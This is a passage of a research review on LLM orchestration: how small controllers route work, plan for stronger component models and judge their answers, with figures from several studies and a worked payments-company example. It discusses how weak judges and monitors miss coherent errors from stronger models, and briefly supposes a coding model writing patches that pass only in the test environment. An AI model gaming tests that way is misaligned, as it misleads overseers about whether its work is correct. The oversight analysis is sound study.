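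E3-ORCH has a harder job because it plans as well as routes. It sets a milestone, divides it into subtasks, assigns them, runs independent ones at the same time, and reads the results before setting the next milestone. With so many decisions in a run, it is hard to tell which ones led to a success, so Liu and colleagues restart runs from the same point with different decisions and compare the results. During training, the share of calls going to the cheaper worker rose from 62 to 77 percent on GAIA but fell from 55 to 32 percent on a simulation of household chores. The controller's size mattered more than it did for the Conductor's choice of workers. A controller with 3 billion parameters scored lower than the 7-billion version on every benchmark, with 15.2 against 20.5 percent on GAIA when both directed small workers.

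### New tasks and new components

A router could do well in these tests by memorising which model does best on each benchmark, so all four systems were tested on something that wasn't in their training.

The gains on new tasks are real but often small. The Conductor beat each of its workers on three benchmarks that it hadn't trained on. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 93.3 percent against GPT-5's 90.8, but the test has only 30 questions, so the difference is less than one question. When Nielsen and colleagues capped the length of every worker's answer, the gap on AIME grew to 20 points, probably in part because several short answers leave more room for working than one does. Trinity matched or beat every worker on four new benchmarks, again by narrow margins. These new tasks were also quite similar to the training tasks, since most were mathematics, science or programming problems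 with answers that a program can check.

In a harder test, Su and colleagues replaced all of Orchestrator's models with ones it had never used. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 37.1 to 22.0 percent, but the new set didn't include GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1, probably the strongest of the new models, scored 19.8 percent alone with basic tools, so Orchestrator still did slightly better than it. The same was true on the other two benchmarks.

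E3-ORCH also handled new workers. During training, its workers were about as capable as the controller, and Liu and colleagues introduced GPT-5-mini only for the evaluation. When they added a third, larger worker to the original pair, the score on GAIA rose from 20.5 to 23.1 percent. MasRouter, an earlier trained router, lost about eight or nine points on average when they extended its list of workers or their descriptions.

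Orchestrator and E3-ORCH both take a description or ranking of each component as input, so a new component only requires new text. Trinity has a separate output for each model and would need more training to use another. The Conductor falls somewhere in between. Nielsen and colleagues say that it adapts to arbitrary sets of workers, but they tested it only on subsets of the seven it had trained with. The trouble with unfamiliar workers that *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* reports therefore depends a good deal on whether the controller gets information about its components as input or learns it in training, so it is not a fixed limit on small controllers.

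A controller that chooses components by reading descriptions of them depends on those descriptions being right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed accurate and stable profiles. A component that does well on ten sample tasks and badly afterwards would keep getting work until someone updated its description.

A controller does not have to be more capable than its components to get good results from routing. Controllers much weaker than their components have repeatedly got better results than the best component alone, and two groups found that a small model trained for the job was a better controller than a frontier model without that training.

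### The router in ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length before answering.

GPT-5's router, or "autoswitcher", was out of action for part of launch day, and as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day (reproduced in Willison 2025). The models themselves had not changed. Altman said that OpenAI was adjusting the point at which the router switched models and would make it clearer which model was answering. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose laboratory studies routing, told Fortune (2025) that he suspected the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, though he couldn't confirm it.

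In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its $5 plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Those users got the fast model unless they selected the reasoning model themselves. Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the router.

Accounts of the reason differ. Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes OpenAI's release note, which presents the change as a way "to maximise choice". *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent, but that people preferred quick answers and the number of daily users suffered. This second account is a brief summary of other reporting, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the router may well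 have been sending hard questions to the better model and still failed because it gave too little weight to the wait, a problem that greater skill at answering the questions wouldn't have fixed.

### What the success signal leaves out

A router gets better at whatever its developers reward. The four research systems learned mainly from tasks with known answers, where a program or another model could check whether a run had succeeded. ToolOrchestra used GPT-5 as the judge, so a far stronger model helped to train the controller. A weaker judge might have managed, because GPT-5 only had to compare a name or a date with the correct one, but someone had to supply the correct answers. Su and colleagues also generated about 4,000 practice tasks and discarded those that language models couldn't solve in eight attempts, so that part of the training included only tasks that existing models could solve.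 It is much less clear how to train a small router for work that no available judge can assess.

These systems also learned from the outcome of a run and had no separate signal for faults that the outcome hides. Suppose the payments company trains its router on whether repairs pass the tests, and one of its coding models writes patches that work only in the test environment. That model's repairs pass more often than the other models' repairs, so the router learns to send it more jobs. The pass rate rises, but the company charges more customers twice.

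None of the four papers measured whether the controller would notice such a fault, so they don't test the detection claim. The company could have an engineer inspect a sample of repairs after release and use the verdicts to train the router. The router would then learn to avoid the bad model, but only because the engineer had caught the fault.

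## Breaking down the task and instructing components

When a controller chooses the wrong component, usually only one attempt fails, and the controller can then try another component. A wrong plan does more harm because every component then works on the wrong problem, even if a capable component solves that problem very well.

Suppose the payments company's controller reads the complaint about double charges and guesses that customers are clicking the "Pay" button twice. It tells the coding model to disable the button after the first click and to write a test that clicks it twice. The coding model does both, and the test passes. Customers still pay twice whenever the bank's reply is lost, because neither model checked the code that resends the charge. The coding model might well have found the real cause if the controller had passed on the complaint.

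How good do the plans have to be? Say the coding model repairs 80 percent of faults alone, 90 percent with a correct plan and 20 percent with a wrong one. If a share q of the controller's plans are correct, the system repairs

90q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 70q percent

This is better than the coding model alone only if q is above 60/70, or about 86 percent. A weaker coding model can gain more from a correct plan. If it repairs 50 percent alone, 75 percent with a correct plan and 20 percent with a wrong one, the plans help once about 55 percent of them are correct. A controller that plans correctly 70 percent of the time would therefore raise the weaker model's repair rate and lower the stronger one's.

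The controller can plan less accurately if it lets the component depart from the plan. If the stronger model then succeeds at 60 percent of the badly planned jobs instead of 20 percent, plans that are right 67 percent of the time are good enough.

### A strong manager with a weak worker

Liu's software-repair study used 200 faults from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source Python projects. The manager, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could only read and write text, while the worker, GPT-5-mini, could open files, edit code and run commands.

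The manager first gave workers up to three questions to investigate, such as where a function is and how it handles default values. Liu set this limit after a manager assigned 317 questions for a single fault and crashed the system. After at most three rounds of reports, the manager wrote a plan that named the cause of the fault, the files to change, the exact changes and what to leave alone. The worker then had up to three attempts, with corrections from the manager between them.

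| Arrangement | Faults repaired | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 plans and reviews, GPT-5-mini does the work | 124 of 200 | 62 |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 120 of 200 | 60 |
| Sonnet 4.6 only reviews GPT-5-mini's work | 106 of 199 | 53 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 101 of 200 | 51 |

With a strong planner, the weak worker did about as well as the strong model alone, and the difference of four faults is too small to mean much. Liu estimates that the team also used about a fifth as many of the expensive model's tokens. Most of the benefit came from the planning, since a manager that only reviewed finished work added two points.

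Liu then put a second GPT-5-mini in charge. On a subset of 50 faults, this pair repaired 21, while GPT-5-mini alone repaired 22 and the team under Sonnet 4.6 repaired 32. The weak manager's plans looked reasonable but named files that didn't exist or proposed changes that didn't address the cause, and the worker carried them out faithfully. Further rounds tended to produce new wrong ideas. The pair used roughly five times as many tokens as GPT-5-mini alone.

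Liu's claim that directing requires a capability gap rests on this comparison, but a difference of one fault is too small to support it, especially as Liu reports that identical runs can differ by ten percentage points on small subsets. The comparison also can't separate the effect of having no gap from the effect of a weak manager, because the GPT-5-mini pair had both. Separating them would require pairing a strong manager with an equally strong worker, or a weak manager with a strong worker, and the study includes neither. The subset does show fairly well that the stronger manager got 11 more repairs out of the same worker with the same procedure.

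Liu's tests of different instructions fit the point about freedom. When the worker had to follow every plan exactly, it repaired 26 of the 50 faults, and in eight cases it produced no patch, typically because the manager was wrong about how the code was organised. With full freedom on every attempt, it repaired 27 but sometimes abandoned good plans. The version that repaired 32 gave the worker freedom on its first attempt and exact corrections afterwards. In one case from an earlier version, the worker found that the repair needed a parameter missing from every exploration report, so the manager could not have planned for it.

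Surprisingly, managers did worse when they could open the code themselves. They would read a file, decide the fault was already fixed, and stop. With access to the code, the team solved none or one of five development tasks. Without access it solved two, and three once the manager could ask for more exploration. Five tasks are far too few to establish this, but Liu's explanation is at least plausible. Developers train models to do whole tasks by themselves, Liu argues, so a manager with a worker's tools starts doing the worker's job, and does it badly.

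### A weak controller with a strong component

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the arrangements that Liu left out. Its controller never works on the task directly. It can either finish the task or create a component, for which it specifies an instruction, the background information the component will see, the tools it may use and the model that will run it. Each component works for up to 50 steps and reports back, and the controller can delegate up to ten times.

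The test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that often require searching the web, reading attached files and reasoning in several steps. The component was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the weak controller was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash directing Gemini 3 Flash | 132 of 165 | 80 |
| Qwen3-8B directing Gemini 3 Flash, after training | 113 of 165 | 68 |
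| Gemini 3 Flash alone, in the OpenHands framework | 109 of 165 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B directing Gemini 3 Flash, before training | 94 of 165 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone, in a simple loop | 81 of 165 | 49 |

Ruan and colleagues conclude that orchestration is useful even with a weak model in charge. They base this on a comparison with the simple loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Using untrained Qwen3-8B as the controller produced 13 more correct answers than the loop did. But Gemini 3 Flash by itself in OpenHands, a widely used framework for running agents, got 15 more than the system with the Qwen3-8B controller. So the weak controller was better than very little structure, but worse than good structure without a controller.

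The top row counts against Liu's conclusion. A model directing copies of itself did much better than the same model alone, despite having no capability gap. Some of the gain probably came from doing more work, since the team cost 79 cents per question and the simple loop cost 7 cents. Even so, a controller evidently doesn't have to be more capable than its components for its planning to help.

Part of the planner's job is to decide what each component should know. Ruan and colleagues tested three approaches on 50 GAIA questions. Teams answered 86 percent correctly when components received only an instruction, 84 percent when they received the controller's whole history, and 96 percent when they received the parts of the history that the controller judged relevant. Components with no history lacked details from earlier steps, and those with all of it had to work through much irrelevant material.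 At the payments company, the coding model needs to know that the duplicates follow lost replies from the bank, but it doesn't need every page of the complaint file.

### Training a controller to plan

Ruan and colleagues produced the trained controller in the table by recording 2,000 examples of Gemini 3 Flash directing components on a separate set of tasks and training Qwen3-8B to imitate them. With the same component, the score rose by 11.5 points, or 19 questions.

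Copying examples of delegation probably did little for Qwen3-8B's own ability to answer GAIA questions, so the gain seems to come mostly from better coordination. Some of that improvement was persistence, as the trained controller made 56 percent more attempts. The cost per question rose from 36 to 68 cents.

This method needs a good planner to imitate, which here was the stronger model. *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) avoids that need by training its controller with reinforcement learning, as Su and colleagues did for ToolOrchestra. The MAS-Orchestra controller designs a whole team in one step, choosing which components to create and how information passes between them. It receives a reward of 1 if the team's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the trainers need correct answers but no examples of good plans.

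However, a controller that designs everything in one step receives no intermediate results, so unlike Liu's manager, it can't change a plan that turns out to be wrong.

A controller can also improve without changing its model. Ruan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 study records of a Gemini 3 Flash controller at work and rewrite its standing instructions over five rounds. With a mixture of models as components, the score on GAIA rose from 72 to 75 percent, a gain of only five questions, but the cost fell substantially, from 70 to 57 cents per question.

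### When larger components made no difference

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the components while keeping the controller fixed. It also used GAIA, with Qwen3 models throughout. The controller could call on a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader, and the researchers could switch its written-out reasoning on or off. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with an 8-billion-parameter controller.

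| Controller's reasoning | Components with 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| Off | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.3 |

With reasoning on, the system answered one more question out of 165 when its components were almost 19 times as large. With reasoning off, larger components recovered some of the lost performance, but even with the largest, the system did far worse than with reasoning on.

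A question about a character's reply in an online video shows the effect of reasoning. Without reasoning, the controller called a video-analysis tool that didn't exist, got nothing back, and repeated the call until it had used all 15 turns. Better components would not have helped, because the plan depended on the missing tool. With reasoning, the controller recognised that there was no such tool and found the line with a single web search.

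Żywot and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on the controller's capacity. Their results support this if capacity means reasoning, but not if it means size. When every part of the system reasoned and the components had 8 billion parameters, a controller with 8 billion parameters scored 24.8 percent and one with 32 billion scored 21.2 percent.

Size may have mattered so little because the two models hardly differed in task capability on this test. Working alone with the same tools and with reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 21.8 percent and the 32-billion-parameter model 23.0 percent. Swapping one for the other could therefore bring little gain in either role. The similar scores also make it less impressive that the smaller model could direct the larger one without loss.

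The components' jobs were small too: each call covered one search, one program or one reading of a file, and the controller did the reasoning between calls. The choice of component mattered much more in Ruan and colleagues' system, where a component could work for 50 steps. With the same Gemini 3 Flash controller, the score ranged from 61 percent when the component was Claude Haiku 4.5 to 80 percent when it was Gemini 3 Flash. A controller that divides the work into small pieces can use weak components, but it must do more of the hard reasoning itself.

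### Moving the stronger model between roles

A company that can afford only one strong model in a team must choose whether that model plans or does the work. Kim and colleagues tested both options. Their teams had one controller and three components, and answered questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 100 questions that require information from several websites. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column is calculated from the differences they report.

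| Strong and weak model | Strong controller, weak components | Weak controller, strong components | Strong model in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19 | 21 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 | 23 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 37 | 42 | 43 |

In all three families, the team did better with the strong model in the component roles, and Kim and colleagues infer that the components' capability matters more than the controller's. Each lead of two to five points on 100 questions is weak evidence by itself, though the agreement across families strengthens it somewhat. The comparison also isn't quite even, because using the strong model for the components gives the team three strong members instead of one.

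The most striking result in favor of weak controllers comes from the Claude models, but the paper reports it inconsistently. In a chart, the team with the weak controller scores 42 percent and the all-strong team 32, an improvement of almost a third. OpenAI's and Google's models showed nothing similar. In a table, however, the all-strong Claude team scores 43, the figure given above, which puts it one point ahead of the team with the weak controller. Because the two baselines differ so much, the result is poor evidence that a weak controller ever helps.

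Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams. Seven had a controller, and all seven scored below a team made entirely of the stronger model, by 12.6 points on average. The other six had no controller and settled their answers by debate, and they averaged two points above the comparable team of only the stronger model.

The lowest score of the seven, 17 percent, came from Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5. Neither is a weak model, so a lack of capability doesn't explain this score and can't account for all of the 12.6 points. Perhaps the two models misread each other's instructions and reports, since the researchers didn't adapt the prompts to particular models or pairs.

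In the same paper, Kim and colleagues used the text that team members produced to estimate how far errors spread through a team. On this measure of "error amplification", a single agent counts as 1. They estimated it at 17.2 for teams whose members worked separately, with nobody checking their answers before the system combined them, and at 4.4 for teams with a controller that checked the answers.

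The amplification factor of 17 estimates extra work caused by failures of coordination, not the increase in wrong answers. The ratio of actual error rates was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The factor also did not predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.66). Across all six benchmarks, teams with a controller succeeded 46.3 percent of the time, single agents 46.6 percent and unchecked teams 37.0 percent. Checking seems to have kept teams from doing worse than single agents, but did not make them better.

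### Tracing failures to the controller

Another way to compare the roles is to look at which one causes failed runs. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined failures by hand in four systems, which wrote research reports, produced code, browsed the web and answered questions from stored documents. Each system used GPT-4o as the controller, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o as components. On average, the researchers attributed 67.7 percent of failures to bad planning or routing by the controller and 32.3 percent to the components' errors in using tools.

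The controller's share of failures was highest, at 79 percent, in the system that worked from stored documents, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports or chose a poor search strategy. The controller was also responsible for most failures in the web browser, even though broken image links and unexpected pages caused many problems for the components there.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the count is partly unfair to the controller. A controller sometimes detected a component's error and rearranged the work to get around it. This saved some runs, but it also gave the controller more to keep track of, and many controllers lost their place in the task, repeated themselves or stopped too early. A failure that began with a component could therefore be counted as the controller's.

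Another of their experiments supports this. They measured how uncertain the controller was about which component to call next, and fitted a curve to the rise and fall of this uncertainty during a run. When they replaced the components' reports with correct information, the size of the main swing fell from 3.16 to 0.49, so much of the controller's apparent indecision was a response to unreliable reports.

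The attribution also isn't enough to determine how capable a controller should be. GPT-4o directed models of about its own level, and there was no weaker controller to compare it with. Two thirds of failures involved a planning error, but that figure doesn't show how many of those failures a stronger model would have avoided.

The paper has better evidence on that question, and it counts against simply putting the strongest model in charge. On 679 generated tasks with seven components, GPT-5 completed 11.7 percent as controller, while Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 43.8 percent. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, completed 7.4 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 29.7 percent. Lowering GPT-5's reasoning effort raised its share of correct steps from 25.1 to 30.2 percent. Zhu and colleagues call this a "Reasoning Trap" and think that a model's long reasoning crowds out its instructions and the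 components' reports.

Żywot and colleagues found nearly the opposite, since reasoning raised their controller's score from 12.7 to 23.0 percent with components of its own size. The difference may lie in what the controllers had to read. Żywot and colleagues' controller received a short summary at every turn, which left room for reasoning, while the controllers in Zhu and colleagues' tests read a growing log of everything the components had returned.

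Scoring may also have affected the results, because Zhu and colleagues judged individual steps against checkpoints fixed in advance, which could penalise a strong model for taking a valid shortcut. GPT-5's failure on whole tasks is harder to explain away because it was so large, and it is consistent with the model's poor results as a controller in the routing studies.

### Why the studies disagree

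The conclusions of the four main studies seem incompatible. Liu concludes that the controller must be stronger, and Żywot and colleagues conclude that its capacity matters most. Kim and colleagues conclude that the components' capability matters more, while Ruan and colleagues found a use for a weak controller. Their measurements are easier to reconcile. The next table shows the gain, in percentage points, that each team measured when it upgraded one role and left the other unchanged.

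| Study and models | Stronger controller | Stronger components |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, software repair | +22 | not tested |
| Ruan and colleagues, GAIA | +23 | +19 |
| Żywot and colleagues, GAIA | −4 | +1 |
| Kim and colleagues, OpenAI models | +13 | +15 |
| Kim and colleagues, Google models | +14 | +19 |
| Kim and colleagues, Anthropic models | +1 | +6 |

Kim and colleagues' results don't show that the controller is unimportant. When the components already used GPT-5, upgrading the controller from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 added 13 points, nearly as much as the equivalent upgrade to the components when the controller already used GPT-5. In most of these experiments both roles mattered, and which one mattered more depended on the set-up.

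The size of the capability gap between controllers explains some of the variation. Qwen3-8B is far behind Gemini 3 Flash, and the upgrade added 23 points. Żywot and colleagues' two controllers were almost equal on the test, so there was no gain from upgrading. But the gap can't explain all of the variation. On Kim and colleagues' capability index, the two Claude models are about as far apart as the two OpenAI models, yet the Claude controllers were nearly interchangeable.

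Results vary even more by task. Kim and colleagues also ran teams in which the controller and its components were the same model. Such teams raised the average score on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. One component could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. The same kind of team cut the score from 56.8 to 28.2 percent on PlanCraft, a test of crafting objects in Minecraft.

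To craft a stone wall in PlanCraft, for instance, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. The controller had one component research the recipe and another check the inventory, although looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory. Only the third component's work was necessary. A more capable controller might have recognised that this job shouldn't be divided. Ke and colleagues leave that decision to the user, who can limit the controller to one component. They do so partly because they found that a team often helps little even with hard competition mathematics.

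Differences in budget explain another apparent conflict between results. The best-supported result in Kim and colleagues' paper is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. We would expect this from the earlier arithmetic, because a bad plan can do more harm to a component that does well alone. But Gemini 3 Flash was already above 45 percent on GAIA and still improved a great deal by directing copies of itself. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so every message between agents left less for the task. The teams in Ruan and colleagues' paper and in Liu's had much larger budgets than the single agents they were compared with.

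Apart from Ruan and colleagues' imitation experiment, the controllers in these four studies had no training in directing other models. The results therefore mostly show how well a general model plans when it is only prompted to direct others, and a much weaker model tends to plan worse under those conditions. The small Conductor, which was trained to direct other models, outscored the best of its workers.

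Many of the smaller differences may be noise. Gaps of one fault in 50, one question in 165, or two points on 100 questions are too small to show which role matters more. The 11-fault difference between Liu's managers is much harder to dismiss, as is the 38-question difference between Ruan and colleagues' untrained Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Flash, and both favour the stronger planner.

The results claim is therefore false as a strict rule for planning. A controller can clearly improve results by directing components as capable as itself, and a trained controller can direct more capable ones. But planning demands more of the controller than routing does, because an untrained small model can waste much of a strong component's ability when it writes the instructions.

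The payments company could avoid this by having the coding model write the plan instead of its weak controller. The controller would send the coding model the original complaint, ask it to find the cause and propose the steps, and perhaps ask another strong model for a competing proposal. Trinity's controller does much the same when it assigns a large model the role of "thinker". The company's controller would no longer have to understand the payment code well enough to say what should change, but it would still have to decide whether the coding model's account of the fault is believable and, if there are two proposals, which to follow.

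## Judging answers that no test can settle

Suppose the coding model returns a patch that builds each charge's identifier from the customer number and the invoice number. It explains that every invoice has its own number, so two different charges can never share an identifier. But the company uses one invoice number for the whole life of a subscription, so from the second month on, the bank would ignore every subscriber's payment as a repeat of the first. All the tests pass because none of them covers subscriptions, so the controller has to judge the patch by reading it.

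A model that judges an answer without a reference solution reads the problem and the answer, writes out some reasoning and gives a verdict. As it reasons, it often solves at least part of the problem itself and compares the results. Here, it would work out the identifiers for a subscriber's January and February payments and find that the identifiers are the same. A controller that only follows the coding model's argument would find nothing wrong, because the conclusion does follow from the claim about invoice numbers.

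Both habits can mislead a weak judge. It rejects correct answers if it solves the problem wrongly, and it may accept a well-argued wrong answer if it follows the argument instead. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found the second effect in Qwen3-8B. On factual questions, this small model accepted more answers when it could see the reasoning behind them, mainly because it accepted wrong answers that it had at first rejected.

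### Which errors get past a judge

*Variation in Verification*, which paired 15 models as judges with the same 15 as writers, covered about 4,400 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Every model attempted each problem 64 times. The study measured a problem's difficulty by the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the models, so it could separate the effects of problem difficulty, writer strength and judge strength.

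As problems got harder, judges mainly became more likely to reject correct answers. Their rate of rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. When GPT-4o was the judge, its own solution contained a mistake in 39.1 percent of the cases where it rejected a correct answer to a hard problem. A controller that rejects a correct answer wastes another attempt, and does more harm if it replaces that answer with its own.

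A judge that compares answers with its own can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer. When the component is also wrong, the two pick different wrong options about half the time, so the judge rejects about half of the wrong answers. The average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones is about 25 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. On the hardest logic questions, judges scored below 50 percent.

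Wrong answers from stronger models were harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every answering model had gotten wrong at least once, so the gap doesn't just reflect stronger models failing on harder problems. Weaker models contradicted themselves or made basic arithmetic mistakes, while stronger ones were more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which left few visible signs of the error.

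Qwen2.5-72B was stronger than the first writer but weaker than the second on fairly hard problems, where it solved about 40 percent and Qwen3-32B solved about 60 percent. The drop from 68 to 17 therefore fits the detection claim. But nearly every judge in the study caught fewer errors as the writers got stronger, so part of the drop seems to come from the errors themselves, not from how the judge's ability compared with the writer's. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly found, across seven models, that larger size and further training greatly improved accuracy, but the models' explanations made their errors no easier to detect, and sometimes harder.

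The value of a stronger judge depended on how hard the problem was. *Variation in Verification* measured judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which they accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's ability to solve them. On hard mathematics, it levelled off. Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both reached about 70 percent on one set of hard problems, even though Qwen3-32B solved one and a half times as many. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points. Evidently, a judge that can solve a problem may still fail to spot errors in another model's answer.

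With strong writers, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a judge than the small Qwen2.5-7B, because neither caught much. GPT-4o was probably no better at this mathematics than the strongest writers, so we can't conclude from this study that judge strength stops mattering, or know what a judge much better than those writers would have caught.

### How much a check adds

The two rates determine how far a controller can rely on the answers it accepts. If the component is correct with probability p, the true acceptance rate is t and the true rejection rate is n, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

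pt / (pt + (1 − p)(1 − n))

The numerator counts correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second term in the denominator counts wrong answers that it accepts. The table applies the formula to a weaker and a stronger component. The true rejection rates are those that Qwen2.5-72B achieved. The components' accuracies and the true acceptance rates are assumed.

| | Weaker component | Stronger component |
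|---|---|---|
| Component's accuracy (p) | 50% | 90% |
| True acceptance rate (t) | 90% | 95% |
| True rejection rate (n) | 68% | 17% |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 74% | 91% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 answers | 160 of 500 | 83 of 100 |

The company should still prefer the stronger component, because fewer wrong answers reach customers. But the controller's check raises the share of correct answers only from 90 to 91 percent and lets through 83 percent of the errors. A manager who saw only the 91 percent might well conclude that the controller was doing a good job.

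Dividing the correct accepted answers by the wrong ones makes the check's contribution easier to see:

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × t/(1 − n)

The first factor depends on the component and the second on the judge. The judge multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9/0.32, or about 2.8, in the first system and by 0.95/0.83, or about 1.14, in the second. A judge that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often leaves the odds unchanged. For 99 percent of the stronger component's accepted answers to be correct, the judge would have to reject about 91 percent of its errors instead of 17 percent.

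### Newer judges and written proofs

The models in *Variation in Verification* are now old. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models as judges of proofs that language models had written for Olympiad-level problems. Human experts had graded every proof, and the models were given neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme.

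The smaller models did better than their size might suggest. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gap came from the smaller models accepting flawed proofs, the error that matters most for oversight, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often on average than the frontier models. They rejected sound proofs about as often as the frontier models did.

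Prompt wording could matter more than the choice of model. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27 points, because it led the model to reject many sound proofs.

Small judges typically missed errors in two ways. Sometimes they repeated the flawed step in their own words and declared it valid. Other times they noticed that an argument was missing, supplied one themselves and gave the proof credit for it. Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for prompts that would prevent such misses. One of the twelve prompts it found makes use of the second habit by asking the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if it needed any real repair.

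Using GPT-OSS-120B, at least one of the twelve prompts exposed 137 of 140 errors in flawed proofs. Using Qwen3.5-35B, the same prompts exposed only 90. Individual prompts rejected up to 37 percent of sound proofs, which led to a second search for a better balance between catching errors and accepting sound proofs. The resulting judge makes twelve calls to the same model and accepts a proof if at least eight approve it. On one set of proofs, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, about the level of the frontier models.

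Naik and colleagues conclude that effective proof checking doesn't require a frontier model. This is good evidence against a strict version of the detection claim, since it suggests that small judges often miss errors they are capable of finding. But a stronger model wrote the small judges' prompts, and the search for effective prompts relied on proofs that people had already graded. A company with no graded patches couldn't tell which prompts worked.

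A capable model can also be a poor judge of its own work. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93.4 percent of the time. A controller that asked the same model again would therefore rarely get a warning that the proof might be wrong. Critiques by other models separated correct proofs from incorrect ones well.

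### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

The payments company can use both a cheap judge and an expensive one by having its controller settle the clear cases and pass the others to an engineer. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out the best way to do this when the weak judge, here the controller, gives each answer a score w, its estimated probability that the answer is correct.

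Suppose an engineer's review costs $50, releasing a faulty patch costs $1,000 and discarding a good one costs $200. For a patch with score w, the expected cost in dollars is 1,000(1 − w) for accepting it without review and 200w for rejecting it without review. Accepting is cheaper than a review if w is above 0.95, and rejecting is cheaper if w is below 0.25. Patches with scores in between should go to the engineer. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy always has this two-threshold form, provided that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80 percent of patches with a score of 0.8, for instance, are good.

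To be useful, a judge's scores must be sharp, meaning often close to 0 or 1, as well as calibrated. If 70 percent of patches are good, a judge that scores every patch 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but every patch still goes to the engineer.

A sharp judge that isn't calibrated is more dangerous. Suppose the controller gives 100 patches a score of 0.97 and 20 of them are faulty. Releasing one of these patches costs $200 on average, four times as much as a review, but the policy never sends them for review. Strong components are likely to cause this because their errors are coherent, and judges tend to accept coherent errors. Since the engineer sees only the uncertain cases, the company gets no sign that anything is wrong with the confident ones.

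Kiyani and colleagues therefore send a small random sample of the confident cases to the strong verifier as well. Whenever the strong verifier finds a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold if the answer had scored above it, and lowers the threshold slightly if it hadn't. The rejection threshold works in a similar way. Over enough cases, this keeps the share of wrong answers that the system accepts unchecked close to a chosen target, however bad the weak judge is. If the weak judge is useless, the strong verifier has to do more work.

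In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in small Sudoku grids one digit at a time and DeepSeek's chat model scored each move. With a strong check on every move, the system solved 44.2 percent of the puzzles and used 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The two-threshold policy solved 43.1 percent with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. With no strong checks, the system solved 33.6 percent. The policy reduced strong checks by less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak judge's scores were less sharp. It solved 60 percent of those problems with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5 percent with 2.8 checks.

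These results are encouraging, but both strong verifiers had access to the correct answers. An engineer doesn't have them and may miss the subscription fault as easily as the controller. The weak judge was probably more capable than the small model it was scoring, so the experiments don't show how much work a judge weaker than the model it scores would save.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If the engineer reviews a random 5 percent of the confident acceptances, they will soon find a fault that occurs in one of every ten patches. But a single disastrous patch still has a 95 percent chance of going out without review.

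### Components trained to satisfy the judge

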